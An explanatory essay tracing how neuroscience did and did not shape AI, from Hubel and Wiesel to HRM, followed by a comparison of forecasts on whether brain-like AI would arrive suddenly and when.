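In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from a cat's visual cortex while showing the cat dots projected from glass slides. One neuron did not respond to the dots but fired when the edge of a slide cast a moving line. By 1962 they had described two kinds of cell. A simple cell responds to an edge at a particular angle in one small place, while a complex cell responds to an edge at that angle anywhere in a slightly larger area. They suggested that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle.

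Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this arrangement into a program called the Neocognitron in 1980. Its S-cells look for a small pattern, and each C-cell becomes active if any of several neighbouring S-cells has found it. In one dimension, with S-cells that look for a bright pixel to the right of a dark one, it works like this:

```
image       0 0 1 1 0       0 1 1 0 0    (the same bar, moved left)
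S-cells      0 1 0 0         1 0 0 0
C-cells       1   0           1   0
```

C-cells respond the same way after a bar moves. Fukushima alternated layers of S-cells and C-cells, so that later layers recognized larger shapes and depended less on their exact position. He also gave all the S-cells that detect the same pattern the same weights, so the network had to learn each pattern only once. This was an engineering shortcut, because the brain has no known way to copy the strength of one synapse to thousands of others.

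The Neocognitron learned without labels, by strengthening the connections of whichever cells responded most. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a similar architecture, a convolutional network, on 7,291 handwritten digits from American envelopes. It misread 5.0 per cent of 2,007 new ones. By 1998 a larger version misread less than 1 per cent of a different collection of digits, and banks were using such networks to read several million cheques a day. But other methods did about as well on digits, and most researchers in computer vision ignored convolutional networks for another decade.

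### The jump in 2012

The ImageNet challenge tested programs on photographs from 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and the picture counted as an error if all five were wrong.

| Year | Winner's error | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Features designed by hand |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Features designed by hand |
| 2012 | 15.3% | AlexNet, a convolutional network with 8 layers |
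| 2013 | 11.7% | Convolutional network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Convolutional network with 22 layers |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Convolutional network with 152 layers |

The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2 per cent, so the winner's result looked like a sudden improvement to anyone who followed only this competition. Within two years nearly all the leading entrants had switched methods. People who followed convolutional networks had more warning. In 2011 a Swiss team's network had made about half as many mistakes as human volunteers in a contest to recognize German traffic signs.

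AlexNet's designers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had far more data and computing power than LeCun did in 1989. Their network had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's, and they trained it on 1.2 million pictures for five or six days using two graphics processors. Better training methods mattered too. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and found that modern techniques removed about 60 per cent of its errors without additional data.

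AlexNet contained a second idea from neuroscience. Active neurons often inhibit their neighbours, and a step modelled on this lowered its error by 1.2 percentage points. Engineers soon dropped the step because it didn't help in later networks.

A 2020 comparison gives a better idea of how much Hubel and Wiesel's findings contributed to AI. Researchers at Google trained a transformer on images without the small local detectors that convolutional networks slide across a picture. It did worse than convolutional networks when it learned from ImageNet alone, but slightly better when it first trained on about 300 million pictures. The design based on the cat's cortex was therefore very useful while data were scarce, but a large enough collection of pictures could replace most of it. Neuroscience did not supply the other ingredients, which were backpropagation, shared weights, labelled photographs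 and fast chips.

### The transformer's different origin

The transformer owed little to brain research. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were working on translation programs that had to represent a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. They let the program return to the original words and assign a weight to each. To interpret "it" in "the dog chased the ball until it burst", a network might give "ball" a weight of 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and the other words 0.1 in total, then mix their representations in those proportions. They called this method attention, but it has little beyond the name in common with theories of attention in psychology.

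In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google kept attention but removed the loops that had made earlier language networks read one word at a time, so graphics processors could handle all the words of a training sentence at once. The new design was less like a brain, which is full of loops, but it translated better after less training. Neuroscientists later noticed that its mathematics resembles some models of the hippocampus. As with temporal-difference learning, an idea that started in AI later helped people think about brains.

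### Tsien's formula

Some researchers have announced much faster routes from the brain to AI. Joe Tsien, a neuroscientist who became famous in 1999 for engineering a mouse that learned faster, thought he had found the rule behind intelligence. His university's press release, published as Medical Xpress' *Our brains have a basic algorithm that enables our intelligence, scientists say* (2016), presented it to the public. Tsien (2016), in *Principles of Intelligence*, called it the theory of connectivity and gave the rule as

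N = 2ⁱ − 1

Here i is the number of different inputs to a small circuit, and N is the number of "cliques", groups of neurons that each respond to a particular combination of inputs. Four inputs give 15 cliques: 4 for single inputs, 6 for pairs, 4 for triples and 1 for all four together. Cells that respond to one input would recognize something specific, such as rice, and cells that respond to several would represent something more general, such as food.

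*Brain Computation Is Organized via Power-of-Two-Based Permutation Logic* (Xie, Fox and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory in Tsien's laboratory. The researchers recorded from 527 neurons in the amygdala of nine mice as they ate biscuits, sugar pellets, rice and milk, and found all 15 kinds of response. They found 15 kinds again in six other brain areas, using social encounters or frightening events, and in hamsters as well as mice. As the theory predicted, dopamine neurons were different, and most responded to all four frightening events.

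Finding 15 groups is much less impressive than it sounds. Sorting neurons by which of four foods they respond to gives at most 15 groups, plus the neurons that respond to none, so the prediction succeeds whenever no group is empty. If 527 neurons each had a 30 per cent chance of responding to each food at random, even the smallest group, the neurons that respond to all four, would have about four members.

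Xie and colleagues compared their counts with a random model and found significant differences in several areas. In one part of the frontal cortex, 95 of 520 neurons responded to all four frightening events and 114 responded to none. If the responses had been independent, with the same averages, those counts would have been about 27 and 38. Both counts could be higher simply because some neurons react to anything alarming. In the upper layers of another cortical area, the pattern was close to random.

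The same recordings show a more interesting difference between the layers of that area. In the upper layers, 65 per cent of the responsive cells reacted to only one event and 1 per cent reacted to all four. In the deep layers, 26 per cent reacted to only one and 23 per cent to all four. A theory of the cortex should explain this difference, but the finding doesn't depend on Tsien's formula.

The team also deleted the NMDA receptor, which synapses need for much of their strengthening, from excitatory forebrain neurons in mice, starting at six weeks of age. All 15 groups were still there months later, and the researchers concluded that development builds them in advance. However, the mice had already had six weeks to learn, and random connections would also have filled the groups.

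The formula only counts combinations and contains no learning rule, which is the biggest problem for someone who wants to build a learner. A commenter on the LessWrong post *This one equation may be the root of intelligence* called the formula "the most brain-dead way you could possibly implement a classifier", because it reserves cells for every combination. With 40 inputs, a circuit would need over a trillion neurons, more than ten times as many as a human brain has. Tsien had pointed this out himself and suggested small modules with four or five inputs each. Random mixing, which Byrnes describes in the cerebellum, can provide much of the benefit without covering every combination.

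*Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* rejected Tsien's manuscripts on the theory, though other peer-reviewed journals accepted them, according to ProPublica's *A Visionary Without a Country*. His annual grants fell from about $1.7 million in 2009 to $540,000 in 2017, partly because he had moved from experiments to theory. Augusta University's *Silence is golden when it comes to how our brains work* (2018) describes another idea he was promoting by then, that neurons encode information in the silences between their spikes. He resigned in 2019 during a dispute about his links to China that was unrelated to the theory. When ProPublica profiled him, he was chief scientist of a start-up in Shanghai, working on a self-driving car that he hoped would prove the theory right. No widely used AI system seems to have come from the formula.

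### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 a small network from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, attracted millions of views online because it seemed to beat much larger models with a design based on the brain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, start from the observation that higher areas of the cortex work more slowly than lower ones. Their network has a slow module H, meant for planning, and a fast module L, meant for details:

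```
repeat up to a set limit:
    repeat N times:
        repeat T times:
            low = L(low, high, puzzle)
        high = H(high, low)
    answer = read(high)
    if the network judges the answer finished: stop
```

The network has 27 million weights. Its main test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, then has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported 40.3 per cent correct, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2 per cent for Claude 3.7. They also reported near-perfect results on very hard Sudoku puzzles, which the LLMs they tested could not solve at all. (The near-perfect Sudoku result seems to come from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles rather than the advertised thousand.)

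Wang and colleagues also compared the trained network with a mouse brain, measuring how many independent directions the activity of a group of neurons varies in. If activity varies equally in ten directions, the measure is 10, and if it varies along only one, the measure is 1. The slow module scored 90 and the fast one 30, a ratio of about 3, compared with about 2.25 in the mouse cortex. The two modules scored nearly the same before training. The researchers admit this evidence is only correlational. Both modules are also ordinary transformer blocks, so the resemblance to a brain is mostly in how the researchers connected them.

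The organization that runs the puzzle contest then took the system apart. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that it did well for its size, with 32 per cent on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but it got only 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The analysts then changed one part at a time and measured the effect on the public tasks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
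| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 percentage points, without any tuning |
| Let the network revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes of the outer loop instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the worked examples from the test tasks | 31% instead of 41% |
| Use 30 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | About 4% below the best result |

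The two speeds, the main idea from the brain, made little difference. Repeated revision mattered much more, especially during training. A network trained with 16 rounds of revision scored over 15 points higher even when it could answer only once.

The analysis also found that when the system solves a test grid, it receives only the grid and an identification number, not the puzzle's worked examples. It must have learned during training which rule belongs to that number, so it can't attempt a puzzle that was not part of its training. This makes it a poor example of general reasoning.

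Later work mostly agrees. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights, which scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that a substantial part of this network's score came from solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes most of the original system's gains to repetition rather than hierarchy. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), networks with loops kept correcting their answers over 16 steps, whereas a plain transformer hardly improved.

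Loops are a principle of the brain, but engineers had already put a transformer in a loop in 2018, with a similar way of deciding when to stop. The best LLMs have since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, so the small networks' remaining advantage is their small size and low cost.

### Laboratories working from the brain today

The Thousand Brains Project follows Mountcastle's idea most closely. It grew out of Numenta, a company Jeff Hawkins founded in 2005 to build AI from theories of the cortex, and became a separate non-profit in 2025 with support from the Gates Foundation. Hawkins thinks each column of the cortex learns complete models of objects by tracking where a sense organ is on the object, and that the columns then vote on what they are sensing. The project's software, Monty, does this without backpropagation. In 2025 its developers reported that Monty could identify 77 simulated household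 objects and their orientations after far less training than a vision transformer needs, and could learn new objects without forgetting old ones. But the developers ran the tests themselves, and Monty has a built-in representation of three-dimensional space that suits this task.

In 2025, Verses, a company whose chief scientist was the neuroscientist Karl Friston, published AXIOM, a game-playing program that builds on Friston's theory that brains act to reduce surprise. The company designed a set of simple video games and reported that AXIOM learned them better in 10,000 steps than a leading program from Google DeepMind did. Another company, Pathway, presented a language model the same year whose connections strengthen by a form of Hebb's rule while it reads. Pathway says the model performs about as well as GPT-2 at the same size, but GPT-2 dates from 2019.

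Investors have also backed people with no finished design. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab, started in January 2026 with $180 million to find ways for AI to learn from much less data. Its founders treat the brain as proof that this is possible, but don't plan to copy it closely. The Astera Institute, a California non-profit, funds brain research led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao and work on brain-like AGI led by Dileep George, who once worked with Hawkins.

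None of these groups seems to have published a result in which a brain-based design beats standard methods at a widely useful task, such as translating, writing software or driving. Their best results are in learning from few examples, where a system that learned like a brain should first show an advantage. Independent tests of that ability on tasks the developers didn't choose would be much more informative than another comparison with an old LLM.

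### How long the next idea might take

Hubel and Wiesel published their first paper in 1959. The Neocognitron followed 21 years later, a network trained by backpropagation after 30 years, commercial cheque reading after about 37 and AlexNet after 53. The wait before 1989 was partly for a learning rule, and much of the wait after that was for data and faster chips. LeCun applied backpropagation to the architecture only three years after the influential 1986 paper on the method, so an idea from the brain can go unused until somebody supplies a missing part and then advance quickly. One case can't establish a typical delay, but it suggests that the whole process takes decades and the last step perhaps a few years, if computers are powerful enough.

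With other supposed successes, it is harder to tell whether the brain research came first. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari games stored its experiences and trained on them again later, and its designers compared this with the way a rat's hippocampus replays recent events during rest. But Long-Ji Lin had published the method for computers in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton's well-known report of replay in sleeping rats. The method didn't come from neuroscience, though the comparison may have encouraged people to use it.

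Lists of successes also leave out ideas that went nowhere. Hinton's capsule networks, which he based partly on small columns in the cortex, did very well on handwritten digits in 2017 but never replaced convolutional networks on harder images. In the same year George's company Vicarious published a model based on the visual cortex that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out bots. It needed only a tiny fraction of the training data that a convolutional network did, yet few people adopted it. If researchers have tried 200 such ideas and four became important, the success rate is 2 per cent, but a history of AI will mention mainly the four. (The numbers are invented, because nobody has counted the failures.)

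The measured delays have a similar bias. We can measure a delay only after an idea has succeeded, so a discovery from 2005 that will take 40 years to become useful is not yet counted. This makes recent discoveries seem to become useful faster than they do.

Byrnes could reply that all these systems lacked the cortex's actual learning algorithm, so their failures don't show how well that algorithm would work. That is fair, but Tsien also believed he had found the brain's basic rule, and supporters of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model credited its scores to the wrong part of the model. Researchers should remove the brain-like part of a new system and run it again before concluding that the system works because it resembles the brain.

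## Whether a breakthrough would be sudden, and what dates follow

Convolutional networks interested few researchers for decades and then took over computer vision in about two years. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to follow a more extreme version of this pattern. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once a brain-like system does anything impressive that existing AI can't, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research (30 would be 15 people working for two years).

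Byrnes expects a sudden change in what the algorithm can do, even though people will discover it gradually. When the commenter who had worked in a cortex-modelling lab doubted that people would work it out all at once, Byrnes agreed and said they had already been working it out for decades. He thinks that shortly before superintelligence, the field will look like probabilistic programming does today, which has enthusiasts, a few good benchmark results and some niche uses, but which most people in AI ignore.

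### Thirty person-years or millions

Byrnes contrasts his guess with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which LLMs develop into superintelligence by automating AI research. In October 2027 of the scenario, 330,000 copies of an AI researcher each think 57 times as fast as a person. Byrnes calculates that they do about 1.6 million person-years of research that month (330,000 × 57 / 12).

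One of the scenario's authors replied that this count leaves out how hard it is to divide research among many workers. If the 330,000 copies get only as much done as 100 researchers who think 50 times faster than the copies do, the month's work equals about 240 years of work by a team of 100 people, or 24,000 person-years. The author still expected progress from the first importantly useful AI to superintelligence to take thousands of person-years at the very least, and put the speed Byrnes described at roughly the 95th percentile. Byrnes's figure in that exchange was "dozens or hundreds" of person-years. He lowered it to 0–30 in the later post without giving a calculation, so both numbers are best treated as expressions of the same intuition.

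Byrnes bases this intuition mainly on the idea that a brain-like system can't become useful early by imitating human text, the way LLMs did. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Once AlphaZero's designers had a method that could reach the level of a skilled human, they needed very little extra work to far exceed that level. Byrnes can't think of any obstacle that would keep a brain-like system from reaching superintelligence but still let it use language and do useful intellectual work.

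He adds that a system at human level would be easy to improve. Its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make copies and let the copies share what they learn. Developers who got stuck on a detail could look it up in the 100,000 or so papers neuroscientists have already written about how the brain works. Byrnes calls this a "neuroscience overhang", and thinks most of these papers will become useful as soon as somebody understands the broad outline.

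Greenblatt draws a different lesson from Go. A version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. But Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power if the developers choose the best network size at each level. His skilled player is two standard deviations above the middle, better than about 98 per cent of players, and his strongly superhuman player is 5.5 standard deviations above that. He expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computing power at the level of top humans. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 would take roughly 40,000 times as much computing power. Before AlphaZero, programs also took many years to pass through the human range in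 chess and Go.

Games are weak evidence for either side. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because the rules of Go determine who has won, but a system has no similar way to check whether its new scientific theory is right. Byrnes's argument depends on the remaining work being mostly scaling up, with no further hard ideas, and not on AlphaZero being typical. Go can't show whether that is true of a cortex-like algorithm.

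### Whether a weaker version would come first

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card will be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch, which is partly why he expects so little warning. A small group that needs few chips doesn't have to impress investors or sell an early product, so its engineers can improve the system instead of preparing it for customers. He thinks superintelligence may well arrive before the developers finish their first round of testing.

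Greenblatt thinks somebody will get a much less efficient version working first. It might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match the best human experts, while already beating them at some tasks. A company with a large data centre could still run it. Greenblatt therefore expects AI to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

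How long the wasteful stage lasts depends on how quickly researchers can make the algorithm cheaper. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes quotes three estimates for LLMs. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a fourfold improvement a year, which is a halving every 6 months, and Gundlach and colleagues found about threefold, or a halving every 7½ months. A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten halvings:

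```
halving every 6 months:   10 × 6 = 60 months = 5 years
halving every 8 months:   10 × 8 = 80 months = 6.7 years
```

If a brain-like algorithm improved at this rate, the world would have at least five years' notice. Byrnes thinks the usual account of LLM progress is somewhat misleading, and that any truth in it comes from LLMs' heavy dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. He also expects researchers to make the algorithm efficient while it still runs only toy problems, as some are already trying to do.

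This is possible, but success on toy problems doesn't always carry over to harder ones, as Hinton's capsule networks showed. A team might have to fix a new inefficiency each time it moved to a bigger problem, which would slow the last stage of the work in the way Greenblatt expects.

An early version could also become useful in combination with an LLM. Greenblatt suggests training a brain-like system partly on human text, so that it performs reasonably well before its learning algorithm is complete. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. He argues that a smart person who hears something she doesn't understand asks the speaker what he means, whereas an LLM learns to say the same thing in the same situation. A module that made her repeat what she heard would probably make her understand less. Greenblatt answers that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on miscellaneous programs makes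 them better at quite different tasks, and that developers only need to be able to make *some* use of human data. That seems right, because even if the two kinds of learning don't mix inside one network, a company could let an LLM handle language and leave the learning of unfamiliar tasks to the brain-like part.

Byrnes compares LLMs to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that, on this analogy, LLMs would do a substantial share of human work before the new paradigm overtook them, which would take a year or two and vast computing resources. That would be fast, but much less sudden than a few people with a graphics card surprising everyone. A reader who also expects a slower transition estimates that it would take six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

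### Twenty parts

The commenter who imagined the brain's algorithm as 20 separate innovations, each useful by itself when it evolved, thought that finding only some of them should produce a somewhat intelligent machine. It could be an AGI that is ruinously expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker. Finding the rest might then take a long time. The former cortex modeller similarly hoped that brain-like systems would learn badly before they learned well, so that their developers would see the danger coming.

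Byrnes accepts that such systems may work badly at first. He argues that nobody will find them impressive at that stage, because LLMs will already do everything they can do, better and more cheaply. He expects the work to be nearly finished by the time they can do something LLMs can't.

Some invented numbers show what this answer depends on. Suppose the algorithm has 20 equal parts, each adding 5 percentage points of performance, and existing AI stands at 90 per cent of what the complete algorithm could do:

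```
parts found      10    11    ...   17    18    19    20
performance      50    55    ...   85    90    95   100   per cent
```

With 18 parts, after what might be decades of steady progress, the brain-like system has only caught up. Until then, anyone who judges it by results will call it a failure. The 19th part puts it ahead, and the 20th completes it. The research itself was gradual, so this version of Byrnes's claim survives the objection that every part should help by itself.

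The conclusion doesn't hold for every set of numbers. The table includes a case in which one part is worth 62 points and the other 19 are worth 2 each, and another in which each missing part halves performance.

| How performance depends on the parts | Existing AI | Part that puts the brain-like system ahead | Parts still missing then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equal parts | 90% | 19th | 1 |
| 20 equal parts | 50% | 11th | 9 |
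| One part worth 62 points, found last | 90% | 20th | 0 |
| One part worth 62 points, found first | 90% | 16th | 4 |
| One part worth 62 points, found first | 50% | 1st | 19 |
| Each missing part halves performance | 50% | 20th | 0 |
| 20 equal parts | over 100% | none | – |

If existing AI stands at only 50 per cent, people have warning while nine parts are being found. If one part provides most of the value, the order of discovery matters more than the number of parts. Finding that part last takes the system from 38 to 100 per cent in one step, while finding it first makes the approach look promising very early. If Byrnes is right that the cortex holds the missing ingredient, the real situation would be close to the case where the most valuable part comes last.

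The row with halving represents a reply from another commenter, who compared the brain to a steam engine. Inventors developed the modern steam engine through a series of simpler machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The same could happen to people who copy the brain, since they don't discover its parts in the order in which they evolved. The virtual fly whose correct learning rule failed at first is a small real example. The reply is a good answer to the argument from evolution, but it shows only that a sudden breakthrough is possible. Engineers can also substitute something crude for a missing part, and most machines still do something with a poor substitute.

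The table also leaves out the time it takes to find each part. If researchers find one part every two years, the single missing part in the first row would take two years, the top of Byrnes's range, and the nine in the second row would take 18. But a system that has just overtaken LLMs would attract money and people. If researchers then found parts five times as fast, all nine would take less than four years, so the work could finish fairly quickly even with many parts left to find.

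The level of existing AI is the number that has changed most since Byrnes wrote. Each improvement in LLMs raises the level a brain-like system must reach before anyone notices it, which makes it more likely to appear late and, as Byrnes predicts, suddenly. If LLMs go past 100 per cent, his prediction would become irrelevant, because even a complete copy of the brain's algorithm would not outperform them, and people would want it only if it were cheaper or needed less data.

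There should also be more warning than the example suggests, because a single percentage hides differences between abilities. A brain-like system could be far behind LLMs overall and still be clearly better at one thing, most likely learning an unfamiliar task from a few hours of experience. Byrnes allows for early versions that make money in robotics without attracting much attention. People who test new systems on fast learning, rather than on overall performance, might see the change coming several parts earlier.

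### Byrnes's dates

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", counting from 2025, but adds that nobody knows. He doubts that anyone will get there in under five years, based on his impression of where researchers stand, but he doesn't rule it out. He says it could also take longer than 25.

His case against long timelines is that AI has moved quickly before. Deep learning was a marginal field in 2012, and GPT-4 arrived in 2023, only five years after the first LLMs in 2018. Much of that time went into building data centres and training experts, and both could already be available for the next paradigm. His case against short timelines is that 2050 is too soon for anyone to be confident of success by then. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither gives much reason to choose a particular date between 2030 and 2050, or to expect success in that range at all.

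One reader drew the opposite conclusion from Byrnes's premises. This reader argued that if LLMs won't reach AGI, their success is no reason to expect a better paradigm within ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. Another reader replied that computing has only recently become cheap enough for experiments on the scale of a human lifetime. They estimated that a lifetime's worth of computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. But they thought cheap computing alone didn't justify putting the chance of a better paradigm within ten years above about 25 per cent.

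### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra built a whole forecast around the cost of computing. Her draft report of 2020 estimates when "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will become affordable to train. It uses several biological comparisons, which she calls anchors, and one of them is the computing a human brain does while growing up:

```
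brain:               10¹⁵ operations per second
30 years:            10⁹ seconds
one lifetime:        10¹⁵ × 10⁹   = 10²⁴ operations
with inefficiency:   10²⁴ × 1,000 = 10²⁷ operations
```

The factor of 1,000 is the middle of Cotra's range for how much less efficient a computer would be than a brain. She gave this lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, partly because existing networks needed far more data than a person takes in. Also, 10²⁴ operations would have cost only about $10 million in 2019, and she reasoned that some rich company would probably have trained transformative AI already if that were enough.

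Byrnes replied a year later in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He asked readers to assume that human intelligence depends on an undiscovered learning algorithm very different from deep learning. In that case, the data needs of existing networks are irrelevant, and no company has trained a system that uses the algorithm because none knows what it is.

He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the inefficiency of computers twice. A computer doing 10¹⁵ operations per second might draw 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much power as a brain, so the first line of the sum already includes a large penalty for using silicon. He would put the factor well below 1, because programmers who understand a circuit don't have to simulate its neurons. For example, a laptop multiplies two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes makes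 an exception for the earliest, "thrown-together" versions of the algorithm. This exception is important because Greenblatt's slow transition takes place entirely among early and wasteful versions.

Under Cotra's genome anchor, a transformative model would have about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, which is several hundred million. Finding good values for them would take an enormous amount of computing because feedback is assumed to be slow, as it is in evolution, which tests a genome over much of an animal's life. Byrnes rejects the comparison because he thinks the genome corresponds to the source code of a learning algorithm, which people write, rather than to weights, which a computer has to find by trial and error. If he is right, the computing needed to search through possible genomes is no guide to how much AGI would need.

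Neither anchor can give a date for an algorithm that nobody has found. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022. That is 20 times the lifetime figure, or a fiftieth of it if the figure includes the factor of 1,000. On Byrnes's assumptions, computers became powerful enough some time ago, and researchers have lacked the necessary ideas since then. The anchors are more useful for estimating how long researchers with a new idea would have to wait for hardware, and it seems they wouldn't wait long.

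Turning the idea into a working industry would still take time. Byrnes noted in the same post that deep learning took seven years to go from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a brain-like algorithm would take three to six, because much of the equipment and expertise would carry over. Training shouldn't add much time. DeepMind trained its StarCraft program AlphaStar with 10²³ operations in 14 days, so 10²⁴ operations would take 140 days at the same rate, and Byrnes thought one or two full-length runs might be enough. Overall, he considered it plausible, meaning a chance of more than about 25 per cent, that the algorithm would be used on an industrial scale less than ten years after it was understood.

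The ten years and the 0 to 2 years in his 2025 post start at different moments. The ten years start when somebody understands the principle, and the 0 to 2 years start when a system first does something that LLMs can't. The two periods are consistent if most of the engineering happens while the approach still looks unimportant. But in deep learning, most of the engineering came after 2012, when AlexNet was already famous.

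### Judging a problem by its age

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander bases his forecast on Lindy's Law and doesn't estimate computing power. Under this rule of thumb, something that has lasted some number of years will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects the next equally important invention in about nine more years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so by the same rule something equally revolutionary would arrive about 16 years after 2026.

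These are middle estimates, and Alexander thinks people should pay more attention to the early end. The rule has a simple formula. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the total life of a problem, the chance that somebody solves a problem of age A within the next T years is

chance = T / (A + T)

A problem that has been open for nine years has a 3/12, or 25 per cent, chance of a solution within three years. One that has been open for 16 years takes a little more than five years to reach the same chance. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should put a 25 per cent chance on that paradigm arriving within three to five years, which is about when LLM enthusiasts expect AGI.

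The estimate depends almost entirely on the landmark chosen. Alexander assumes that AGI will probably use deep learning, because he thinks it is a reasonable way to imitate how brains learn. Byrnes expects a much larger departure from current methods. Alexander's list goes back to the multi-layer perceptron, an early artificial neural network, in 1967. If AGI has to branch off there, the median estimate becomes 59 years, with a one-in-four chance within about 20. Alexander's dates are for the arrival of some new paradigm, which may not be the one that leads to AGI.

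The formula is more useful for judging what slow progress in neuroscience implies. People often argue that since nobody has found the brain's learning algorithm after all this time, nobody will find it soon. The table treats the algorithm as a single unsolved problem and measures elapsed time from three defensible starting dates.

| Counting from | Age in 2026 | Solved within 5 years | Within 25 years | Within 100 years |
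|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949, Hebb's proposal about synapses | 77 | 6% | 25% | 56% |
| 1978, Mountcastle's proposal of a uniform cortex | 48 | 9% | 34% | 68% |
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 | 26% | 64% | 88% |

Even on the most discouraging choice, a solution by 2051 has a one-in-four chance, so decades of failure don't justify dismissing it. The most encouraging choice still leaves more than a one-in-three chance that 25 years won't be enough. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years fits somewhere between the second and third rows, at the optimistic end. Another year without an answer would barely change these estimates. The 34 per cent in the second row would fall only to 33.8, because one year adds little to 48.

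The age of a problem is poor evidence, and real knowledge of the field is better. For example, the recordings of error signals in dendrites narrow down how the cortex learns, but the formula doesn't use them. The formula is useful as a check on people who think that a long record of failure or a recent burst of excitement settles the question.

### Growing effort

Progress depends on how much work researchers do, and they do much more each year than they did in 1949. Alexander argues that growth in the number of researchers usually balances the growing difficulty of new discoveries, so advances come at a roughly constant rate. AI has grown faster than most fields, so he treats his Lindy estimates as an upper limit on the wait.

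Counting work instead of years lets the formula account for growth. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the total work the problem needs, the chance of solving it within a given period is the work done in that period divided by the sum of that work and all past work. Suppose the work done each year has grown by 3.5 per cent annually, the rate Yarkoni used for the growth of knowledge, and continues to do so. The chance of a solution within 25 years then rises from 25 to 59 per cent counting from 1949, from 34 to 63 per cent counting from 1978, and from 64 to 78 per cent counting from 2012. The starting date matters much less than it does when counting years, because most of the work is recent whichever date one picks.

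These higher numbers are probably too optimistic. They assume that an hour of work today achieves as much as an hour in 1949, but the easiest discoveries come first. If discoveries have become harder as fast as effort has grown, the original percentages are right. Also, most of the growth in AI has gone into LLMs, and most neuroscientists don't study learning rules, so work on the brain's learning algorithm may have grown much more slowly than either field.

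### AI systems as researchers

Byrnes expected LLMs to help find the next paradigm only in the way that research tools like PyTorch and Google do. That already looks like an underestimate, because leading AI companies now say they use models for much of their programming and a growing part of their research. People still set the priorities and often have to step in on longer tasks.

How much they could hasten the discovery of the brain's algorithm depends on what holds it up. Byrnes says that the path to AGI runs through researchers who play with toy models and publish the results. An AI system can write and run toy models in large numbers at little cost. Experiments on animals are different, because a mouse that needs two weeks to learn a task will still need two weeks. Suppose AI makes all the other work ten times as fast:

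```
half the work is experiments:       1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8 times as fast
a tenth of the work is experiments: 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) = 5.3 times as fast
```

In the first case, a discovery that would have taken 25 years takes about 14. In the second, it takes less than five.

Byrnes's overhang argument favours the second case. If 100,000 existing papers contain most of the details, much of the remaining work is reading, connecting findings and trying them out in code. LLMs can help with all of this, so he can't easily hold both that the evidence is already published and that LLMs will be of little use. But neuroscientists still haven't measured some important things, such as how synapses change across several areas of the cortex while an animal learns, which suggests that experiments make up more than a tenth of the remaining work. In either case, AI help shortens the estimates and takes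 the most years off the longest ones.

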